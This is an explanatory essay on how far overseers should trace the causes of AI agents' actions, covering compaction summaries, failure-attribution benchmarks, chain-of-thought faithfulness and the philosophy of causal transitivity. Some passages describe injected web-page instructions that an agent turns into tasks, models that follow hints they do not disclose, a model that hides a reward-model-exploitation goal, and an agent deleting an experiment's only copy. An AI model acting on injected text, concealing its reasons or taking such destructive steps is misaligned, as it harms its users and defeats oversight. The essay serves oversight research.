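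Like the reference graphs, these labels were annotated with help from language models, and labelling conventions can make a short trace look better than it is. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied the related task of naming the step at which a run failed. On their τ-bench runs and other benchmarks, always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. In most of their τ-bench failures the agent had given up, and the labels placed the failure at that point by convention. Replay could confirm a decisive step in only 66 of 596 failures, and for those, always naming the last step did about as well as chance.

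### When the trace reaches a summary

In long runs, agents often replace older turns with a model-written summary, a step called compaction that *Slipstream* (2026) describes as routine. If the log keeps the original turns, an analyst can treat the summary as an intermediate step and trace it back to them. Otherwise, the trace can go no further back than the summary. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) points out that agents in most benchmarks can recover lost information by rereading their own files, while in real sessions much of the context consists of user instructions that exist nowhere else.

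Part of a summary may have no earlier source, even in a complete log. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) examined 35 failed runs by an agent that used a common compaction program. In 29 of them, the agent caused the failure by carrying out a specific entry in a summary. No earlier tool output supported 22 of these entries, and 3 entries contradicted an earlier output. In one task, the user asked the agent to send a friend film titles that matched the friend's request. The model that wrote the summary turned this into an instruction to send the film list, and the agent sent every title. A trace that went straight back to the user's request would skip the summary, where the meaning changed.

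Tokengeist cannot mark such a step as an origin, because its pruning rule always keeps the strongest edge at each node. Every turn the model wrote after the first therefore gets at least one earlier cause, even if the model invented the content. A fixed minimum score could leave an invented turn without causes, but Tang and colleagues warn that the scores are not comparable across different parts of a graph, so anyone relying on the trace has to compare each summary with the turns it supposedly came from.

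## When does a short trace mislead an overseer?

Suppose an agent has replaced its older messages with a summary that includes the line "Email the March invoices to the new accountant" and an address. The agent is about to send the email, and a one-hop trace leads back to the summary. The user may have asked for the email at the start, or the agent may have read a web page where an attacker had planted the instruction, then listed it in the summary as a task. An overseer should allow the email in the first case and block it in the second, but the one-hop trace is the same in both.

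This suggests a test. A trace is too short for an overseer if two histories that call for different responses would produce the same trace. In symbols, let T(H) be the trace that a history H produces and r(H) the right response to it. The trace is too short if there are plausible histories H and H′ with

T(H) = T(H′) but r(H) ≠ r(H′)

The histories have to be plausible, because someone could always invent one that defeats a given trace. In the invoice example, a second hop passes the test because it reaches either the user's message or the web page. It could still fail if users often paste in text from strangers, because the trace would end at the user's message no matter who wrote the text.

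### When a short trace is enough

The test also shows when an overseer can stop tracing early. If company rules forbid sending invoices to unapproved addresses, the overseer should block the email in both histories and needs only the address to do so. The overseer needs the longer trace to find out afterwards whether someone attacked the agent.

An overseer can usually check a quoted fact by tracing back one hop. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop's agent that reports 11 available T-shirt options. The paper's program counts the options in the tool's response and compares the total with 11, and nothing earlier in the conversation could change the result.

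Short traces are also cheaper. In the same study, asking a language model to diagnose a failed run cost about $0.05, while the cheaper version of a fuller method, which first derives rules for the run and checks the steps against them, cost $0.18. The fuller method raised the share of correctly located failures only from 80% to 83% on runs with a median of 3 steps, but from 30% to 43% on customer-service runs with a median of 36 steps.

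A person can verify one hop by comparing two passages. A five-hop trace requires five such comparisons, and if each hop has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole trace is right only 59% of the time.

### One action can have several sources

Even a long trace can mislead an overseer if it was made to answer a different question. For example, when an airline agent cancels a reservation, an auditor asking which policy governed the cancellation would trace it to a clause in the agent's instructions, but one asking where the reservation number came from would trace it to the user's request.

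*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* introduces A³Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 questions about such cases in recorded agent runs. Each question concerns the policy behind an action, the origin of a value, the effect of an earlier failure, or the origin of unsafe behaviour. The median source is five steps before the action. More than 95% of the questions have several intermediate steps, so a one-step trace would almost always stop short of the source.

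The study's own method needs no access to the agent's model. A small open model reads the run up to the action and then compares two options: the action the agent took, and an alternative without the part in question, such as proceeding without that reservation number. The program computes the difference J between the model's scores for the two options, averaged over both orders of presentation. One backward pass shows how sensitive J is to each token i in the history, and the token gets the weight

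w(i) = ‖∇ᵢJ‖₁ · exp(R(i)/τ)

The first factor is the sum of the absolute slopes of J with respect to the numbers that represent the token. R(i) measures the token's similarity to the auditor's question, and τ controls how much that similarity counts. Each turn's score is the sum of its tokens' weights, divided by the square root of the number of tokens.

Three small models rank the turns this way. If they agree on the top turn, the program reports it as the source. Otherwise, a fourth small model chooses among the top three turns from each ranking. The table compares this system with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that answered the questions directly.

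| Question about | Small models, correct source | Claude Sonnet 4.6, correct source |
|---|---|---|
| Policy behind the action | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Effect of an earlier failure | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Origin of unsafe behaviour | 94.8% | 98.8% |
| All questions | 64.5% | 60.4% |

The overall lead is fragile. Reviewers flagged 17.6% of the benchmark's questions because another source was plausible. Without those questions, the small models led by only 70.4% to 67.9%, and Claude led by 66.4% to 65.0% when the four types counted equally. The high scores on unsafe behaviour suggest that a planted instruction is easy to find once an auditor asks about a particular action. But the unsafe-behaviour questions all come from one collection of simulated attacks, and a better-disguised instruction might be harder to find.

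When the small models misidentified where a value came from, they usually stopped tracing too early. In 73.3% of these errors, they chose a later mention of the information. In one run, a customer asked the agent to look up an address in past orders. A tool returned the ZIP code at step 12, and the agent reused it at step 17. The small models named step 17 as the source, but that step shows only where the agent used the ZIP code, not whether it came from the right order.

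The result depends on the question. In one test, the researchers kept the run and the action the same but changed the question to one with a different source. The ranking score for the original source fell from 0.671 to 0.355, while the new source scored 0.695 (a score of 1 means the correct source always ranks first). As in the Tokengeist tests on τ-bench, the attributions come from models other than the agent's own, so they cannot establish that the agent's model relied on the source.

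### Errors that surface late

When a run fails, an investigation usually starts from the visible failure, which may come long after the decisive error. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median first visible sign came at about step 16.

In one run, the agent tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong folder. The mistake surfaced only at step 23, when the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository. A trace that stopped at this message would look the same if the repository had never existed, in which case the environment would need fixing rather than the agent. A window of twenty steps would also miss the cause, though a trace that follows dependencies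 may reach it in one or two hops, because Git's message depends directly on the current folder.

Zhao and colleagues also had a language model read runs in progress and predict which had already passed the point of recovery. It caught 18.2% of those cases when given only the task's name and 28.8% when also given the task's main requirements. For errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, the share caught rose from 3% to 22%. Without the requirements, the model could not distinguish correct actions from ones that violated them. The requirements helped little with faults in the environment, which show up in the agent's behaviour. The share of those caught rose from 38% to 42%.

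The original error is further back in longer runs. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps. The original error came a median of 48 steps before the end, and in 28.4% of runs more than 100 steps followed it. Steps are counted to the end of the run, so these figures may overstate how long the errors went unnoticed.

An overseer can also mistake a later symptom for the cause. In one run that Barke and colleagues examined, the agent in charge falsely assumed that a PDF had been downloaded and planned around it. Their program attributed the failure to a safety filter that blocked the agent at step 51. An engineer who trusted this diagnosis would have adjusted the filter and left the false assumption in place.

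Researchers have built several benchmarks to measure how often automatic methods find the right step. The usual reference point is Who&When (2025), which contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai et al., 2026) reports the best Who&When results in its comparison. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) introduced TraceElephant, which adds the inputs each agent received and lets researchers rerun the system. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim et al., 2026) introduced TRAVERSE, in which people marked the first mistake in runs on software and computer-use tasks.

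| Benchmark | Step to find | Best reported exact match |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Earliest step whose correction would have saved the run | 32.8% (hand-built teams), 50.0% (automatically built teams) |
| TraceElephant | Earliest point at which failure became inevitable | 33.3% |
| AgentRx | First failure from which the agent did not recover | 36% to 83%, depending on the domain |
| TRAVERSE | First mistake | 26.8% (software), 32.3% (computer use), for general-purpose models |
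| LongRCA Bench | Earliest decisive error that nobody repaired | 24.1% |

The benchmarks define the target step differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Suppose one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent misses it. Who&When's definition identifies the first agent's step, because correcting it would have saved the run, while TraceElephant's identifies the fact-checker's, because the run was still recoverable until the check failed. An overseer deciding which agent to repair may need both steps.

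Liao and colleagues' method starts from the final failure and follows the flow of information backwards. It then works forwards through the steps it found, marking where errors entered, spread or were corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. Finally, a language model judges whether correcting each of up to four candidate steps would have prevented the failure. When a language model picked the candidates directly, accuracy on the hand-built teams fell from 32.8% to 19.0%, which supports tracing how errors spread.

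The method's lead over competing methods is less certain. On the 58 runs by hand-built teams, the lead is about two runs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method found about 35% of the steps across all of Who&When. Zhang and colleagues report 30% to 36% for five older methods using the same model, so the choice of model may explain much of the apparent progress.

An incomplete record also shortens a trace. On TraceElephant, one method found 30% of the decisive steps when given full records, but 17% when given only what the agents had written. In one system, where a lead agent directs several specialists, methods found 8% of the decisive steps in the first third of the run and 52% of those in the last third. Accuracy was fairly stable across the run in the other two systems, so early errors are not always harder to find.

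Human reviewers also struggle with long runs. When two annotators independently marked the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose exactly the same step only 40.3% of the time. Part of the gap between 24.1% and a perfect score may therefore come from runs where no single step is clearly right.

Training may help more than scale. Rahman and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters to find the first mistake in a run, and it did better than all six of the much larger models they tested. They also found harm in runs that had passed their tests, which an overseer who traces only failed runs would miss. In one such run, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room.

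### Causes that the reasoning leaves out

An overseer may read a model's written reasoning in place of a trace, but the reasoning can omit a cause. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by planting hints in prompts. Du and colleagues summarise the results as showing that models frequently follow a hint without mentioning it. An overseer might want to accept an answer the model worked out and reject one it took from a hint, but the written reasoning looks the same in both cases.

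An overseer who saw only the final answers in *Lie to Me* (2026) would have missed nearly every acknowledgement of the hint. The model gpt-oss-120b acknowledged it in 93.0% of its reasoning traces but in none of its final answers. For two other models, the figures were 97.8% in the reasoning and 3% to 5% in the answers. The overall rate of faithful responses is less certain, because two ways of classifying the same study's responses put it at 69.7% and 82.6%. The results differed most for hints that invited the model to agree with someone.

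*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes an unmentioned hint as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the reasoning. A one-hop trace from the answer can reach such a hint. But Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning can also carry a hint's effect without mentioning it. The trace then has to go back through the reasoning to reach the hint.

Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that planned a historical timeline from a prompt that contradicted President Wilson's neutrality. In 27 of 30 samples, the reasoning did not mention how the model would portray Wilson. In the other three, the model treated his neutrality as a fact without mentioning that the prompt contradicted it. Someone who read only the reasoning could not have predicted what the model would write about him.

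Circuit tracing offers a way to compare the reasoning with the computation behind it. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tested a detector on Llama-3.1-8B that works as follows:

1. In each sentence of the reasoning, select a few tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed.
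2. Build a small attribution graph from those tokens and compress it into a list of numbers.
3. Represent the same sentence a second time, by averaging the model's internal values over its tokens.
4. Link the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of representation, and measure how far the networks differ.
5. Flag the reasoning as unfaithful if the difference exceeds a threshold.

The detector was right in 69% to 78% of cases on four datasets, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged only the text. But Shen and colleagues trained and tested it on human labels based on visible signs, such as reasoning that justifies an answer already chosen, so the results measure how well it agrees with those labels, not whether it finds the true cause. Because it builds its graphs only from tokens within each sentence, it can flag a suspicious explanation but cannot trace it back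 to a hint in the prompt.

### Causes outside the transcript

Tracing a single transcript can't reveal causes from earlier sessions. For example, a memory stored last month may record a preference the user stated or an instruction from a malicious document. If the transcript contains only the stored text, the trace is the same in both cases, however many hops it follows. To tell them apart, the overseer needs the log of the session that created the memory.

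Training raises a harder problem, because two models can write the same transcript for different reasons. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) examines such a case, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The model avoided revealing this goal when asked, but it acted on the goal in its answers. For example, it would end a poem with lines about the poem itself, because its training documents described reward models as favouring such lines.

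Tracing the poem's unusual ending back through the conversation would lead to the user's request for a poem, as it would for an ordinary model that tended to write such endings. The attribution graph also contained features for reward-model biases, which were active on the tokens introducing the assistant's turn and contributed to the ending. The hidden goal had become part of how the model represented its role as an assistant.

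The researchers knew which goal to look for, so the case does not show that a graph would reveal an unknown one. Error nodes could also hide the path, as they did in the scrambled malware request. Even a complete graph would end at the prompt and the model's fixed weights. To find out which training documents created the goal, an overseer would need the training records or a comparison with a model trained without those documents.

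## How should one choose where to stop?

A longer trace can reach a planted instruction or an early mistake that a shorter one misses, but each added hop is another chance for error. If each hop independently has a 90% chance of being right, as assumed earlier, a seven-hop chain has only a 48% chance of being entirely right. Raising that to 90% would require each hop to be right about 98.5% of the time.

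Some hops carry no risk of error because the links are recorded. In an agent's transcript, a chain of three lookups has seven hops, three of which only link a tool's result to its call. If the other four are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right 66% of the time. Real errors are not independent. After one wrong step, every later hop may correctly explain something irrelevant. But paths often rejoin, so a trace can reach the right source despite a wrong step.

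The number of paths also multiplies with each hop. If Tokengeist keeps three turns at each of eight hops, it could follow 3⁸ = 6,561 paths. The graphs that Tang and colleagues obtained were far smaller, because branches end at sources and often meet. Tracing time depends mainly on how the method scores an edge. On τ-bench, a full trace took about 1.2 seconds with attention weights, compared with 70 seconds on average, and 817 in the worst case, with a method that removes parts of the text and reruns the model.

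Stopping early saves hardly any computation when a method computes all the edges at once. VTRACE includes paths of every length, and Yuan and colleagues report that it takes a median of about a quarter of a second. Saving the reader's time is harder. A trace that keeps about two-thirds of the turns, as Tokengeist's do on τ-bench, takes only a little less effort to read than the whole conversation.

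Distant causes also tend to become less informative. Every decision a language model makes depends on the first tokens of its prompt, so naming them doesn't explain why it made one decision rather than another. In *Causation as Influence*, the philosopher David Lewis (2000) considers the objection that his theory counts a person's birth as a cause of their death. He agrees that it is a cause, and says people rarely mention it because it is too obvious.

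### When true steps add up to a false whole

Even a chain with no wrong step can support a false conclusion. Transitivity is the seemingly natural principle that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs* (Hitchcock, 2001) describes a standard counterexample from Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused him to duck, and ducking caused him to survive. Yet it would be odd to say that the boulder caused him to survive, because without it he would not have been in danger.

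Let B be 1 if the boulder falls, D be 1 if the hiker ducks, and A be 1 if he stays alive. Then

D = B

A = max(1 − B, D)

When the boulder falls, the hiker ducks (D = 1) and survives (A = 1). If the boulder falls and the hiker doesn't duck, A drops to 0. If the boulder never falls, D drops to 0 but A stays at 1. The boulder's effect on ducking and ducking's effect on survival are therefore both 1, and so is their product, but the boulder's total effect on survival is 0. The two results differ because the chain includes the boulder's effect through ducking but omits the danger the boulder creates.

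Something similar could happen in a model. Suppose a user makes a misleading remark that would normally cause the model to answer incorrectly, but this time it prompts the model to recheck its work, and the recheck produces the right answer. A trace would lead from the answer to the recheck and then to the remark, even though the model would have answered correctly without the remark.

A second example comes from McDermott's *Redundant causation* (1995). A terrorist is about to press a detonator when a dog bites his right hand, so he presses it with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite caused him to use his left hand, and the press caused the explosion, but the bite did not cause the explosion. This is because the bite affected only which hand he used, and a press with either hand sets off the bomb, not because two effects cancel out. A trace whose nodes are whole turns is prone to the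 mistake of joining such links into a causal chain. If a user asks for bullet points, the request changes the agent's summary, and the summary may lead to an email, but the request for bullet points does not cause the email.

Lewis describes conflicts in which Black makes a move, Red counters it and Red wins. He accepts the odd conclusion that Black's move caused Red's victory. He suggests that people resist this partly because such moves usually help Black and partly because Red would have won anyway. He also appeals to historians, who trace a chain of events and conclude that its beginning caused its end. They have little choice, because over long periods nobody can know what would otherwise have happened. The appeal to historians is weaker for a language model, because an analyst can often rerun the model with the early event changed.

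Hitchcock rejects transitivity. On his account, a cause must have an active route to its effect, meaning that changing the cause would change the effect if everything on the other routes kept its actual value. Suppose a trainee assassin shoots a victim, and his supervisor would have fired if he had not. The victim would have died either way, but if we hold fixed that the supervisor did not fire, the death depends on the trainee's shot, so the shot was a cause. Path patching applies much the same idea to attention heads.

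By this test, neither the boulder nor the bite has an active route to the outcome. But the verdict on the boulder depends on which nodes we include. If we add a node for the boulder being one metre from the hiker's head and hold it fixed, the route through his ducking becomes active. Hitchcock leaves this node out because it would require us to imagine a boulder that never fell but is about to hit him anyway. Analysts make similar decisions when they choose the nodes of an attribution, usually without stating them.

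L. A. Paul's reply is to divide events into aspects. The bite caused the press to be left-handed, but the explosion depended only on there being a press. The equivalent in a trace would be separate nodes for a summary's format and its content. Hitchcock sees no independent need to rescue transitivity in this way, and points out that the boulder is a different kind of counterexample. Unwin (2014), in *Transitivity and the ontology of causation*, argues that aspects do not solve a related problem. If causation is transitive, separate chains that pass through a common event join up, as they would at a summary that merges twenty turns, and it becomes hard to prevent everything from causing everything else.

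In *Two Concepts of Causation*, Hall distinguishes two relations that people call causation, dependence (the effect would not have happened without the cause) and production (the cause helps bring the effect about). Rerunning a model with an early input changed measures dependence, while a trace is closer to an account of production. Deciding which input to block requires knowing about dependence, but production may matter more when reconstructing a particular run.

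A chain can still establish dependence under certain conditions. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) applies conditions from *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to Be Transitive* (Halpern, 2016) to neural networks. One pair of conditions is sufficient: the first event can produce every possible value of the middle one, and every path from the first event to the last runs through the middle one. The boulder example fails the second condition because the boulder endangers the hiker by a path that does not run through the hiker's ducking. The dog bite example fails the first because the terrorist presses the button whether or not the dog bites him.

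Mueller argues that these conditions rarely hold for single neurons, heads or features, since each has many inputs and many paths go around it. The entire residual stream between two layers could serve as a bottleneck, but it is hard to interpret. In an agent's transcript, a summary that replaces all the earlier turns meets the second condition if the agent cannot reread them. It may still fail the first, as in the bullet-point example.

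Mueller advises reading each edge as a local relationship and assuming nothing about two nodes that no edge connects. This advice does not justify discarding causes with little effect on the output. In one study of how Pythia-70M, a very small language model, continues a numbered list, a feature for "next in the sequence" appeared with no causes of its own because the method had kept only nodes that affected the output. Mueller made that feature the target and found a chain leading to it from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences. The new graph also contained features for citations, which may reflect the test sentences more than counting. Restarting from an intermediate feature therefore shows how the model built it but also adds clutter to the graph.

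### Four stopping rules

The simplest rule is to stop only at sources. It suits questions about where an instruction or a value came from, and the analyst does not have to guess a depth. However, it is the most exposed to compounding errors, and it fails when the log is incomplete or the model invented something. In practice, it also needs a limit on hops.

A second rule is to stop when the unresolved share is small. How small depends on the lead of the top source. If all shares are positive and add up to 1, further tracing can only add to what each source already has, and it can add no more than the unresolved share U. The leading source is therefore safe if

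(its share) − (share of the runner-up) > U

This condition also rules out a source that the trace has not reached, because such a source could receive at most U. A fixed cut-off may require far more hops than are needed to answer the question. Getting the unresolved credit below 5% takes 29 hops if each hop leaves 90% of it on intermediates, but only five if each hop leaves half.

The guarantee no longer holds when influences can be negative, because two large causes that nearly cancel can then add up to a small unresolved share. Using absolute values, as in attribution graphs, restores the guarantee, but only for the ranking of scores.

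An analyst can also increase the depth one hop at a time and stop when the leading causes no longer change. This works even when scores have no meaningful scale. However, Tang and colleagues found their limits this way by averaging over many targets with known reference graphs. For a single decision, the ranking may stay the same for several hops only because the trace is moving through restatements of one fact. The analyst should therefore trace more hops after the ranking settles and check how much credit is still moving.

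The fourth rule is to stop at the last point where someone could have intervened. Accident investigators do something similar. According to Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, the causes they identify depend on a pragmatic rule for ending the analysis. In his 1990 account of such rules, investigators tend to stop at an event that is familiar enough to serve as an explanation and that they know how to remedy.

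The advantage is that the trace ends at something a person can change, but the stopping point then depends on who is investigating. For the invoice email, a manager might stop at the employee who approved it, the agent's developer at the summary that turned a web page's text into a task, and a security team at the web page. The last opportunity to intervene is often a person's approval, so the rule tends to put the blame there even if the person saw nothing suspicious. It can also hide a cause that nobody can fix yet. The rule is good for deciding what to repair, provided the trace has already gone far enough to show the alternatives.

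The worked example with sources S and L and intermediates M1 and M2 shows how much the stopping point matters. Suppose M2 is a draft that a person approved.

| Rule | Hops followed | Cause reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at sources | 3 | S, with 0.76 |
| Stop when the leader's margin exceeds the unresolved share | 3 | S, with 0.76 |
| Stop when two successive depths have the same leading source | 2 | L, with 0.24 |
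| Stop at the last point where someone could have intervened | 1 | M2, with 0.70 |

The depth sweep gives the wrong source because L leads after both one hop and two. At that point 0.56 is still unresolved, so S could end up with anything from 0.20 to 0.76, and the ranking can change. Requiring three matching depths would have avoided the mistake here, but a longer chain of restatements would cause it again.

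For questions about outside influence, the best default is to trace back to the sources or, if that is impractical, to stop once the leading source's margin exceeds the unresolved share. A depth sweep is more useful for setting a general limit in advance than for ending a particular trace. An analyst who has to stop before then can honestly report only a set of possible sources.

### Testing the distant cause directly

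None of these rules can detect a chain of true steps that gives a false whole. That takes a check which does not rely on the chain:

1. Choose the distant cause and a realistic replacement for it, and write down the effect that the trace predicts.
2. Rerun the original history several times to see how much the result varies by chance.
3. Put in the replacement and let everything after it respond, including the model's reasoning, its tool calls and the tools' results.
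4. Compare the change in the target with the prediction.

In the worked example, if the shares measure real effects and the replacement removes S's whole contribution, the target's value should fall by 76%. Removing L should lower it by 24%. If removing S lowers it by only 5%, the analyst has probably been wrong to rely on the chain. A 76% drop is good evidence about S but not yet about the route. To check the route, the analyst can repeat the test with M1 held at its original value. The effect should then disappear, because every path from S runs through M1.

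Neither the deletion tests of Yuan and colleagues nor the DeltaTrace method of Liang and colleagues meets this standard, because both keep the written response fixed.

The end-to-end check can fail too. When the analyst removes a cause, a backup can replace it, as the supervisor would have replaced the trainee. Self-repair does this inside models. Two causes may also work only together, like the drug and the aspirin, so removing either one removes the whole effect. A trace that gives each half the credit would then seem to understate both.

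Testing two suspected causes together can distinguish these cases. Measure the target with both causes present, with each one alone, and with neither, and calculate

I = Y(both) − Y(only A) − Y(only B) + Y(neither)

| Relationship | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate contributions | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Both needed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

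It is hard to know which of the many possible pairs to test. Mueller suggests a complementary method that needs less computation, which is to insert a suspected cause where it was absent as well as remove it where it was present. If either of two causes is enough, removing one changes nothing, but inserting one into a history that has neither produces the effect. Removal is the informative test when both causes are needed, since inserting only one does nothing. Running both tests therefore catches causes that one test alone would miss.

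It is uncertain how often redundancy makes the check unreliable. Mueller notes that researchers had found backups in language models, but had not yet shown that large models contain components that are active at the same time and are each sufficient for the same effect. Components with similar roles usually add to each other's effect, so each can be detected. Full redundancy seems more likely in a transcript with repeated instructions, since a user's request and the agent's restatement of it may each be enough to trigger an action.

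Unnatural replacements cause a different kind of error. Mueller repeats an example from Nanda in which the joint activity of two neurons always lies on a circle. Replacing both neurons' values with their averages tests the model at the centre of the circle, a state it never produces. Deleting a user's message can have a similar effect, because the agent's next turn then answers a message that is missing from the conversation. A better replacement for "send the invoices to the new accountant" would be the same request with the accountant already on file. Using several such replacements is safer than using one, because any single replacement may happen to lead to the same action for an unrelated reason.

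### What to report

Two traces of one decision can disagree only because they used different settings. A report of an attribution should therefore state:

- the target, including whether it is the whole action or one part of it, such as the address on an email;
- the unit used for nodes, and whether a tool call and its result count as one node or two;
- the depth reached and the rule that ended the trace;
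- the pruning threshold and any limit on the number of branches;
- the parts held fixed, such as attention patterns or the written reasoning;
- the unresolved share, and which intermediates it is on;
- the end-to-end check, with the replacement used, the number of runs, and the measured effect next to the traced one, or a statement that nobody ran the check.

For the worked example cut off at two hops, such a report would attribute 0.24 to L and 0.20 to S, list the remaining 0.56 as unresolved at M1, and not name a leading source.
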